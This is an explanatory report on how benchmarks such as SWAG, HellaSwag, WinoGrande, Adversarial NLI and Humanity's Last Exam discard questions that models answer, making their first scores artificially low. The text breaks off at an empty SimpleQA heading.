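# Test sets built from questions AI models fail, and their artificially low starting scores

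## Why test builders discard the questions that models can answer

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks sample a subject, such as school mathematics or reading comprehension, and a model's score estimates how much of that subject it can handle. For some benchmarks, however, the builders collect candidate questions, run an existing model on them and discard the ones it answers correctly. The first scores on such a test are low, partly because of the subject and partly because of how the builders chose the questions.

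An item is a benchmark question together with its official answer, and the official answers make up the answer key. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's answer matches the key. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building tests on medical imaging, defines accuracy this way, with every item weighted equally. The score therefore depends on which items are in the set as well as on the model.

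A model can also score points by guessing. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing gets 25% of the answers right on average. This score is commonly called the chance level, though *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls it the guessing floor. A model that knew a fifth of the answers on such a test and guessed the rest would average 40%. With ten options the chance level falls to 10%, and for questions that ask for a written answer it is usually close to zero.

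Developers and outside evaluators run each new model on the same items, so people read a rise in scores over time as progress in the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does this with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions meant to be hard for AI, on which the best accuracy rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a single year. The first score and the rate of increase both depend on the items, but readers tend to take the first score as a measure of how far the models had to go and the rate as a measure of how fast they are getting there.

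### Saturation

According to Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, a new benchmark usually appears when current models score below 50% on it. Scores climb, then flatten at around 90 to 95%, and researchers move on to something harder. By then the test is saturated, meaning that the top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of materials science problems, gives an example. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older test in the same field, but are 18.7 points apart on the FrontierMat problems.

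Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each of 60 text benchmarks with the statistical error in the scores, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. Their index labels benchmarks saturated too readily. It calculates the error as if a test were much smaller than it is, so a four-point gap on a 1,000-item test, with scores near 90%, would still count as high saturation. It also ignores how high the scores are, although their definition of saturation requires top models to be near the ceiling, and they use "stagnated" for models that cluster at a low score. The figure of 29 is therefore probably too high, but nobody in the field seems to dispute that the problem is widespread.

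Saturation on a valid test may simply mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But a developer who wants to know whether the next model is better than the last still needs items that the last one got wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, complained that models had passed the human baseline on the standard language tests of the time and left "little headroom" for measuring further improvement. They named two remedies already in use: filtering the easy items out of an existing set, and having people write new items while a model tries to answer them.

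Writing hard items from scratch takes a lot of work. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a useful item must be too hard for current models to solve reliably, have a well-defined answer, and be something a person can write with reasonable effort. As models improve, more of the items they cannot reliably solve lie at the edge of human expertise, where few people can write them, and they write slowly. Making questions longer or more complicated tends to add ambiguity faster than difficulty. Running a model over a large stock of candidate questions and keeping the ones it fails takes far less work.

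Dropping easy items also has a statistical justification. An item that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank the models, and removing it lowers all the scores without changing their order. An item that every model fails is just as useless for ranking today's models, but builders treat the two differently. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026), which shrank a large collection of tests for models that read images, removed the items that all its models solved and at first kept the ones that all of them failed, because later models might solve them. This is sensible if the aim is to measure future models, but it also means that the filtering can only lower scores.

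*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that designers of exams for people have screened items for discrimination for a century, whereas builders of AI benchmarks generally select for difficulty, diversity or realism. Screening for discrimination means keeping an item if it helps to tell strong candidates from weak ones. It would remove an item that everybody fails, which a screen for difficulty would keep.

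### Accidental cues

Test builders also discard these questions because a model can answer some of them without the skill being tested. People who write many test questions fall into habits that leave clues to the answers. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports such clues in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, and they often used words like "nobody" or "no" for contradictions. A simple word-based classifier that never saw the first sentence chose the right label for 67% of the pairs, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

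Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into the items this classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, compared with 86.5% on the whole test. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress.

Newer models show something similar on multiple-choice tests. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw the answer options without the question did better than always picking the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. Such results need careful interpretation, because a model may rule out an option for good reasons. On *CODAH* (2019), a set of common-sense questions with four options each, two early language models scored 52% and 53% from the options alone, about twice the chance level. One wrong option described someone phoning his mother to say he did not have his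 phone. Rejecting it without reading the question takes common sense, which the test was meant to measure.

Test builders check for cues by withholding something the question is supposed to require. Eltahir and colleagues dropped every question about a long passage that two out of three models answered correctly without the passage. Ok and colleagues ran models without the images and removed the questions that at least two thirds of the models still answered correctly. *ToolGate* (2026) applies the same check to scientific problems that should need simulation software. Two screens without the software left 256 problems. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then solved 121 of them, also without the software, so a problem that appears to need the software may only need a better model.

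If a model can answer an item blind, without the passage, image or tool it is supposed to need, that suggests the item does not test what its author intended. An item that a model answers correctly with everything provided may be sound and merely easy for that model, so discarding it leaves more room for scores to rise but does not make the test more valid. Test builders often discard items for both reasons. In their cleaning step, for example, Ok and colleagues removed both the items that every model solved and those that models could answer blind.

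Discarding questions to remove cues can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues gave the example of removing every contradiction that contains the word "no". The word then appears mostly in pairs with the other two labels, so it becomes a cue that the answer is not contradiction. Discarding easy items also removes some that contain the inferences the test is about, such as that a dog is an animal.

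### What discarding does to a score

Suppose a team collects a pool of 1,000 candidate questions, all of which require a written answer so that guessing doesn't help. The team runs a model, called the screening model, on the pool, and it answers 600 correctly, an accuracy of 60%. The team discards those 600 questions and publishes the other 400, called the kept set. The screening model scores about zero on the kept set. It would score exactly zero if it gave the same answers every time, but in a fresh run it usually answers a few of the questions correctly, an effect called regression to the mean.

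The score fell from 60% to zero because the test builders removed the questions the model could answer, not because the model changed. A reader who sees only a leading model's near-zero score at the published test's release could easily conclude that the model knows nothing about the subject, when it can answer more than half of the questions the builders thought worth asking.

Screens often keep some questions that models can answer. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural understanding, generated 2,200 candidate items and ran four models on them. It kept for manual review the 1,013 items that at most two models answered correctly: 147 that none got right, 256 that one did and 610 that two did. The four models therefore averaged about 36% on those items in the screening run. At least three models answered each discarded item correctly, so the four models' average over all 2,200 candidates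 was between 57% and 71%. Even this milder screen lowered the average by at least 20 points before any person had looked at a question.

### Three reasons for a low score

A low score on a new benchmark can mean that the subject is hard for the models. If so, they would also do badly on unscreened questions about the same subject.

A low starting score can mean that the builders selected the questions because a model had failed them. In that case, readers can't tell from the score whether the subject is easy or hard. They would need the score on the full pool of questions, including the ones the builders discarded.

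A model's failure on a question can also mean that the answer key is wrong, or that the question has no single right answer. Vendrow and colleagues give an example from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems. The question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key gives 2, so a model that answers 14 is marked wrong. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found a question that refers first to ten stalls of cows and later to twenty.

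Errors of this kind can also matter a great deal on hard tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of one leading model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after they corrected the grading and excluded flawed questions. The first figure covers 202 questions, and the second covers the 116 that remained. For this test, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of a separate run. Flawed questions on which the model had happened to match the answer key stayed in, so the correction was almost certain to raise the score. The size of the rise is therefore uncertain, though the flaws the physicists found are real.

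A model's failure does not show which of these reasons caused it. *ARCH-B* describes the items that all screening models missed as "potentially difficult, ambiguous, or invalid" and sends them to a human reviewer. *MS-Exam-Gen* counts how many of 12 models miss each item, and warns that the count depends on which models are in the panel and may reflect ambiguity or disagreement between sources. *FrontierMat* counts it as a merit that 39% of its problems went unsolved by every general-purpose model it tested. That 39% is room for improvement only to the extent that the answer keys are correct.

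In this report, a score is artificially low when it is low because the builders selected questions that a model had failed. Scores that are low because the subject is hard or the answer key is wrong don't fit this definition, though all of these causes can affect the same test. The model in the example does fail nearly all of the 400 published questions, so a score near zero correctly measures its performance on them. But that score is a very poor measure of its performance on the full pool of candidate questions, which is usually closer to what people have in mind when they ask whether models can do physics or read a floor plan.

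## Filtering by algorithm and writing against a model

Researchers first applied both ways of making a test harder, filtering and writing against a model, to language tests between 2018 and 2020. Teams at the time tested general language models rather than chatbots. They trained a model further on the test's own training questions, which is called fine-tuning, and then scored it on separate questions from the same source. Cues were especially damaging in this setup because the question writers' habits appeared in both sets, so a model could learn them in training and use them to score points on the test.

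### SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tests knowledge of everyday events. Each of its 113,000 questions gives the caption of a video clip and the first words of the next caption, and asks which of four endings follows. For example, if a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, she probably puts her fingers on the keys.

The right ending comes from the real caption. Wrong endings are harder to get, because people who write wrong answers leave cues, as Gururangan and colleagues had shown for SNLI. The SWAG team therefore had a small language model generate 1,023 endings for every context. These tended to be on topic but often made little physical sense. However, machine-written text has a distinct style, which a classifier can learn to recognise without understanding the events described.

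Adversarial filtering is meant to remove that difference. The procedure assigns nine generated endings to each context. It splits the contexts at random, trains a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and runs it on the other 20%. A generated ending counts as easy if the classifier rates it less realistic than the real one. For each context in the 20%, the procedure replaces two easy endings with others from the stock that the classifier rates as more realistic. It repeats these steps with a new split and a new classifier until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

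The classifier in SWAG combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, its choice of words and how predictable the wording was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then rated the real ending alongside five of the surviving generated ones, marking each as likely, unlikely or gibberish. They ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time. The team dropped generated endings that workers had called gibberish or ranked best.

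The best model's release score (the score the builders publish with a new test) was 59.2%, compared with 25% for chance. Five crowd workers voting together got 88% on a sample of 100 questions, and one of the paper's authors got 85%.

This selection is milder than in the example of the 1,000 candidate questions. The filter replaced wrong options rather than discarding questions that a model had answered correctly. The classifiers that guided it were also much weaker than the model that scored 59.2%, so selection against that model probably explains little of its low score.

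### HellaSwag

BERT, a language model from late 2018, soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human figure. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how. BERT still scored 74.8% when it was trained and tested on the endings without the context. Keeping the context but scrambling the words of each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With the context removed and the words scrambled, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model in the original SWAG paper had scored with the full question. Some endings are absurd in any context, so part of the score without context may reflect real knowledge, but a score of 60% on scrambled words without context is much harder to explain that way. The paper concluded that BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the generated endings.

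They then reran the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's old generator, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the filter ran out of replacement endings that BERT would mistake for human writing. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model that produced much better text, accuracy fell below 30%. The filter's success therefore depends on the generator as much as on the classifier.

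HellaSwag, the replacement for SWAG, used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to screen them. It kept some of the video captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. On WikiHow, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three. Accuracy rose with length because longer texts give a generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. Longer texts also help people find the mistakes, so HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings.

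On the video captions, the filter lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the surviving "wrong" endings were reasonable. Crowd workers checked the endings over several rounds, and the team replaced those that workers found realistic. It also kept only the 25,000 video contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, presumably because some of the endings that had misled people had also misled BERT.

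On the finished test, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. BERT-Large was the screening model, yet it scored higher than any other model in the comparison. ESIM+ELMo, which had scored 59.2% on SWAG, fell to 33.3%.

Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how hard the test would be for future models. They filtered the WikiHow part with BERT-Base, then tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters, on the resulting questions before any human had checked them. BERT-Large scored 63%. The researchers took this as a sign that a stronger model would improve on the score without solving the task. It also means that one step up in model size was enough to score well above chance on a set filtered against the smaller model.

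### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a model to generate many wrong answers, and it trains a new classifier at every step, which takes a lot of compute when the classifier is BERT. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) filters questions written by people, using an algorithm called AFLite (for "lightweight adversarial filtering"). AFLite removes whole questions without changing the answer options in the rest.

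WinoGrande imitates the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Experts wrote the puzzles so that word associations would not help, but by 2019 models were scoring around 90% on a version of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write 77,000 questions in such pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun and two options to fill it. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 passed.

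The filtering then went as follows.

1. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside for good. It ran the model on the remaining 47,000 or so and stored the model's representation of each one, which is a long list of numbers.
2. It picked 10,000 of these questions at random and trained a linear classifier on them. Such a classifier can only add up the numbers with different weights to predict which option is right. The classifier then predicted the answers to all the questions outside its training sample. The team did this 64 times, with a new random sample each time.
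3. Each question received a score: the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. The team ranked the questions by score and discarded up to 500 from the top, provided that they scored at least 0.75.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 reached the threshold.

To illustrate one round, suppose there are five items, and each classifier trains on two of them and predicts the other three. There are ten ways to choose the two training items, and each item is left out of training in six of them, so it gets six predictions. The items and the counts in the table are invented.

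| Item | Answer | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Priya praised the soup but sent back the salad because the ___ was delicious. | soup | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| B. Tom kept the lamp but threw out the chair because the ___ was broken. | chair | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| C. Lena loved the film but walked out of the play because the ___ was dull. | play | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| D. The piano would not go through the doorway because the ___ was too narrow. | doorway | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
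| E. Omar poured water from the jug into the glass until the ___ was full. | glass | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

Items A, B and C share a cue. The last word is pleasant or unpleasant, and the answer is whichever thing the person treated in a matching way. Sakaguchi and colleagues found this pattern among the questions that AFLite removed from WinoGrande. If a round discards at most two items, A and B go and C stays for now, although it also reaches the threshold. In the next round, the new classifiers can't learn the cue from A and B, so C's score may well drop below the 0.75 threshold and C would survive. AFLite recalculates the scores after every round because a cue only helps a classifier if it appears often enough to be learned.

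Before the round, 21 of the 30 predictions (70%) were correct. On the three remaining items, the unchanged classifiers got 9 of 18 right, which is chance level for two options.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied the theory. For a set of items S, let a(i) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random sample of the other items predicts item i correctly. The expected accuracy on held-out items is then the average of these probabilities:

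R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ a(i)

The ideal filter would find the subset, of at least some minimum size, for which R is lowest. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite estimates each a(i), removes the items with the highest values and repeats. The repetition lowered scores on SNLI, where RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the set left by one pass with a single model and 62.6% on a set of the same size from the full procedure.

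To check that AFLite removes cues, Le Bras and colleagues tested it on artificial data. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, and then gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed the class. With these features, the linear classifier did well. After filtering, few of the points with the extra features remained and the linear classifier failed again, while a more flexible classifier could still separate the circles.

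In real language data, nobody has marked which items contain a cue. An item can get a high score because its wording gives the answer away, or because RoBERTa's representation captures the sentence's meaning. AFLite treats both cases the same way. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that the filter may remove "genuinely easy examples", and people also did worse on the filtered version of SNLI.

AFLite cut WinoGrande to 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those that entered the filter. On the test portion, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT 64.9%, where random guessing would score 50%. Human accuracy, measured by majority vote of three workers, was 94.0%.

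The 79.1% came from a model that had also trained on the roughly 31,000 discarded questions. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 kept training questions, it scored no better than chance. The size of the training set doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 questions drawn from the unfiltered set. It must have learned something from the discarded questions that also worked on the kept ones, which could be common sense or a cue that the filter missed.

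*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of the kept questions are not real Winograd schemas. The original design depends on pairs, in which changing a word or two flips the answer, and AFLite often discarded one half of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of kept questions without a partner at about a third, while the 2022 paper puts it at slightly more than half.

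### Adversarial NLI

People can also write new items while a model tries to answer them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this approach for natural language inference, the three-way task in SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither).

A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that had that relation to the passage. The screening model immediately labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model got the label wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed and moved on. If it got the label right, the worker tried a new sentence, up to five times in the first round of the project and ten in later rounds. Workers earned a bonus for each model error that other people confirmed.

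One passage in the third round was a news report about a motorcyclist who had hit a lamppost. The worker wrote that the lamppost was stationary. Anyone who knows what a lamppost is can infer this from the passage, but the model chose "neither".

A model that disagrees with the writer may still be right, so two other people labelled each apparent error. If both agreed with the writer, the error counted as confirmed; otherwise, a third person could break the tie. The test sets contain only confirmed errors. Sentences the model labelled correctly went into the training data.

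The screening model in the first round was BERT, trained on SNLI and a similar dataset called MultiNLI. For the second round, the team switched to RoBERTa and added the first round's data to the training set. The team trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each try, so that workers could not learn to exploit the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, the team used the same method with the second round's data added, and took passages from news, fiction, speeches and other sources as well as Wikipedia.

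| Round | Screening model | Model errors, before the human check | Confirmed errors | Mean number of tries | Screening model's score on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0.0% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% |

The error rates are percentages of all the sentences that workers wrote, including those that didn't fool the model. In the second round, RoBERTa gave the intended label to about 83% of the sentences, even though workers were paid to defeat it. It scored only 19.3% on the test set from the same round, because that set was drawn entirely from the small share of sentences on which one of the RoBERTa copies had failed.

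Nie and colleagues point out that BERT's zero in the first round is by design, since a single fixed model screened every item. With several copies of RoBERTa, one copy might get a sentence right that another got wrong, so the score no longer has to be zero. It was still well below the chance level of 33%, and they conclude that workers had found weaknesses common to this type of model. That seems right, but the copies had the same design and the same training data, so it would be surprising if their weaknesses differed much.

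The error rates are a better measure of progress than the test scores. Nie and colleagues suggest using error rates to compare models, as long as the writers are comparable and the passages are similarly difficult. On Wikipedia passages, the only source used in all three rounds, the confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% to 8.1% and then 6.9%. The screening models' test scores rose from 0.0% to 19.3% and then 20.4%. The first increase mostly reflects the change from one model to several copies.

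XLNet, another language model of that generation, had the highest overall score among models trained on data from all three rounds, at 55.1%. RoBERTa scored 53.7% overall, with 73.8% on the first round's test set and 44.4% on the third's.

The paper gives no human accuracy to compare with these scores. It reports that the people who checked the items agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as for SNLI. This agreement rate is not a substitute for human accuracy, because an item entered the test set only if at least two of its checkers had agreed with the writer.

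Writing against a model also changes what a test covers. An expert who sorted 500 items from each round found reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, in 38% of the first round's items and 32% of the second's. The share was much lower in the third round, which used a better-trained model and fewer passages from Wikipedia. Workers write more of the kinds of items that fool the model, and the passages they are given limit what they can try.

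### How an item gets in

The methods differ in the event that puts an item, or a wrong option, into the test.

In SWAG and HellaSwag, a new classifier decides in each round which wrong endings to replace, so an ending that survives one round by luck can still be replaced later. This process replaces only wrong endings, so a question stays in the test however easily a model answers it, unless the human check removes it.

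AFLite filters questions by a vote of weak classifiers, which makes luck less important. With WinoGrande's settings, each question received about 50 predictions in the first round. By the last rounds, when nearly all the remaining questions were needed for training, this had dropped to a dozen or so, and the scores must have been noisier. The threshold is also generous, since a question that the classifiers get right 70% of the time stays in. AFLite does not require that a model fail a question, which is one reason RoBERTa could score 79.1% on WinoGrande.

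Each test item in Adversarial NLI is one that a writer got the model to answer wrongly, possibly after many failed tries. If RoBERTa had an independent 16.6% chance of error on every try, its error rate in the second round, a writer with ten tries per passage would find at least one error for about 84% of passages. Real tries are not independent, because writers learn from the model's answers and some passages are harder to write difficult items for. Still, writers can succeed on most passages even when the model gets few sentences wrong, and the test set keeps only the successes. Phang and colleagues studied both sets filtered with AFLite and sets written against a model, and found signs that each kind is harder for the model used to screen it than for other models.

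HellaSwag kept the contexts on which workers agreed most, together with the wrong endings they liked least. WinoGrande's questions had to pass a check by three workers before the filtering began. Both tests therefore selected for questions that people get right as well as ones that models get wrong. Some human check is needed to keep out bad questions, but it makes the gap between model and human scores on HellaSwag (47.3% and 95.6%) wider than it would be on an ordinary sample of such questions.

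### The case for tests that change with the models

The builders of these tests did not expect them to last. The SWAG paper noted that others could run the filter again with better models, and *HellaSwag* developed this into a general argument about benchmarks. A model can do well on a fixed dataset by learning its cues, so it may solve the dataset without solving the task. When that happens, *HellaSwag* argues, researchers should build a new version in the same format, with the latest models as generator and filter. If the new version is again easy for people and hard for models, the models had not mastered the task. Zellers and colleagues would call the task solved only when nobody can produce such a version.

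Sakaguchi and colleagues likewise argued that the field should stop working for years on one static dataset and build datasets that "evolve together with the evolving state-of-the-art". Nie and colleagues described their procedure as a moving target, since they could collect another round of items if models mastered the existing ones. They answered the objection that this costs more than building an ordinary dataset by arguing that ordinary items need checking too, and that a writer trying to beat a model has more reason to do a good job. In their experiments, training on the new items also helped models more than training on the same number of ordinary ones.

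The argument is strong when the old score came from cues, as BERT's score on SWAG largely did. A new version was the natural way to check, and the experiments with scrambled endings independently support the same conclusion. But passing a new version is too strict a general criterion for when a task is solved. Even if a model gets 95% of ordinary questions right, a team with enough candidates can fill a new version with questions it fails. People might also fail a test made of questions chosen because people get them wrong. They scored 60% on HellaSwag's video captions before the team replaced the wrong endings that people found realistic, which gives some idea of the effect, though bad questions were part of the reason for the low score.

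Replacing a test with a harder version also makes its scores discontinuous. Within a year, ESIM+ELMo went from 59.2% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag, and BERT went from 86.7% to 47.3%, although neither model had gotten worse. A plot of the best score on "commonsense inference" over those years will show a sharp drop partway through.

Filtering a test set once also does not settle what a later high score means. WinoGrande was designed so that models could not do well without common sense. GPT-4 later scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), and by 2022 another system had reached 91.2%, which *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* says happened "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". The paper may be too dismissive of the progress, but the score alone could not show how much commonsense reasoning had improved, even on a test built to require it.

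## Expert question sets screened against frontier models

After Adversarial NLI, test builders kept writing questions meant to make models fail, but the writers needed more expertise as the models improved. By the time of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, organised HLE and asked specialists for questions that those models would get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail.

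### From submission to test

The public test has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, including ecology, law and classical ballet. Most require a short exact answer. The other 24% are multiple choice with at least five options, and about 14% of all questions include an image. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

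Each question first had to pass a screening against a panel of models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question. Two more, o1-mini and o1-preview, could not read images, so they tried only the questions without images. GPT-4o then judged whether each model's final answer matched the contributor's.

An exact-answer question passed the screen only if every model on the panel got it wrong. The rule for multiple choice was looser because models can guess. In the main text, Phan and colleagues require the models to do worse on average than random guessing, but in the appendix they require all but one of the models to fail. Both versions allow one right answer on a text question with five options, since one model out of six (17%) is below the chance level of 20%. Only four models tried the image questions, so one right answer on a five-option image question (25%) passes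 under the appendix's rule but not under the main text's.

The screening had to allow for guessing. If six models guess independently among five options, there is about a 26% chance that all six are wrong and about a 66% chance that at most one is right. Requiring every model to fail would have discarded most of the multiple-choice questions that the models could only guess at.

Contributors could also revise a question and test it again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and suggested revisions such as changing the number of answer choices.

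The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. The share of questions that passed could be anywhere from 19% to 100%, because several attempts could belong to the same question. It would be 19% if contributors had tried each question only once, and 100% if they had revised every question until it passed, taking a little over five attempts on average.

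Even the true pass rate would show only how often the whole panel of models failed together, not how well each model did on the submitted questions. The screen rejected an exact-answer question whether only o1 or all six models could answer it. Phan and colleagues also give no error rate for the full pool, unlike Nie and colleagues, who gave one for Adversarial NLI, so readers can't work out how far the screen lowered the scores.

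Phan and colleagues point out that a question can stump the models without testing advanced knowledge. Reviewers with graduate degrees therefore graded the questions that stumped the models and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers chose the final set. Second-round reviewers were told to mark down questions that were difficult only because they needed a calculator or running code, since the screening models had neither.

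The reviewers still considered whether models had failed a question. Questions were usually supposed to be at graduate level, but the first-round instructions allowed an easier one if the model had failed it. In the second round, a challenging question counted as borderline if at least one model had answered it correctly. The organisers expected each review to take three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so some wrong answers got through.

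After the first release, the organisers removed questions in which readers or student auditors had found major errors, as well as questions whose answers were easy to look up. To find the easily searched questions, they looked for ones that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, then checked them by hand. This removed some questions that a model with search could answer, but Phan and colleagues report that the scores of leading models stayed about the same.

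### The first scores on HLE

| Model | On the screening panel? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text only) |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% (text only) |

These scores come from new runs on the finished set, with o3-mini instead of GPT-4o as the judge. For the four models on the screening panel, the score is a re-run baseline, meaning the model's score on the kept questions in a separate run from the one used to select them. In the new run, o1 answered about 200 of the 2,500 questions correctly. It may have already answered a few of the multiple-choice questions correctly during screening, since those could pass even if one model got them right, and it presumably answered others differently the second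 time.

A model that guessed on all 600 or so multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8%, depending on the number of options. Four of the eight models scored less than that overall. Phan and colleagues mention that models can do worse than chance on these questions, as one would expect if the questions were included because models had picked the wrong options.

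The table does not cleanly compare models used in the screening with models that were not. Grok 2 was not on the panel, yet it scored lower than three of the four panel models in the table. Screening against the six panel models had probably removed most of the questions that a similar model could answer.

On the text questions, o3-mini scored highest, with 13.4% to o1's 7.8%. It was far ahead in mathematics (18.6% to 7.4%) and physics (15.3% to 6.9%), level in computer science and behind in the humanities (5.2% to 8.8%). The questions had not been selected against o3-mini, but if that were the only reason for its higher score, it should lead by a similar amount in most subjects. Much of its lead therefore looks like real skill at mathematical reasoning, though the lead might be larger or smaller on unselected questions.

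### Low scores by design

Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design", because the collection process tries to filter out questions that existing models can answer. They attribute the remaining correct answers to noise in the models' responses, and chose to leave those questions in the test rather than filter again. They also warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". A rise from 3% to 5% may have little to do with ability, because a model can get a few per cent right through guesses and answers that vary between runs. Sampling error is too small to explain such a rise, since a score of 3% on 2,500 questions has a margin of error of only about two-thirds of a point.

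These caveats appear in the results section. The abstract, which far more people read, presents the low accuracy as evidence of "a significant gap" between models and human experts, without mentioning that accuracy is low partly by design. A chart near the beginning also sets the HLE scores beside the models' much higher scores on older tests. Part of the difference comes from the screening, but the chart doesn't show how much. There probably was a large gap between models and specialists at the time, but the paper reports no human score on HLE and so does not measure that gap.

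The screen can also make models look more overconfident on HLE than they are on the full set of candidate questions. The models had to state their confidence in each answer, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 73 to 89 percentage points. Phan and colleagues concluded that models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. But suppose again that a model answers 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and that it gives its confidence as 60% every time, which is exactly right on average. On the 400 questions it failed, its confidence is still 60% but its accuracy is zero, so it looks overconfident by 60 points.

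A model will appear overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, however well calibrated it is in general. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were not among the models used to screen the questions, yet they also had large gaps between confidence and accuracy, at 73 and 80 points, so at least some of the overconfidence is probably real. It could be much smaller on ordinary questions.

### GPQA

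The builders of GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tested its difficulty on people instead of models. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes on average and could use the web freely. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

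GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers commonly report, contains 198 questions. A question qualified if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This is also selection by failure, but of non-experts rather than a model. The rule makes the non-experts' score on Diamond artificially low and the experts' score artificially high. It has no such direct effect on GPT-4's score, which was 39% when the benchmark came out, compared with 25% for chance. It may have an indirect effect if models also tend to get wrong the questions that a clever person with a search engine gets wrong.

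Requiring both experts to answer correctly also removes many questions with a wrong answer key, which a screen that only requires models to fail can't do.

### SimpleQA

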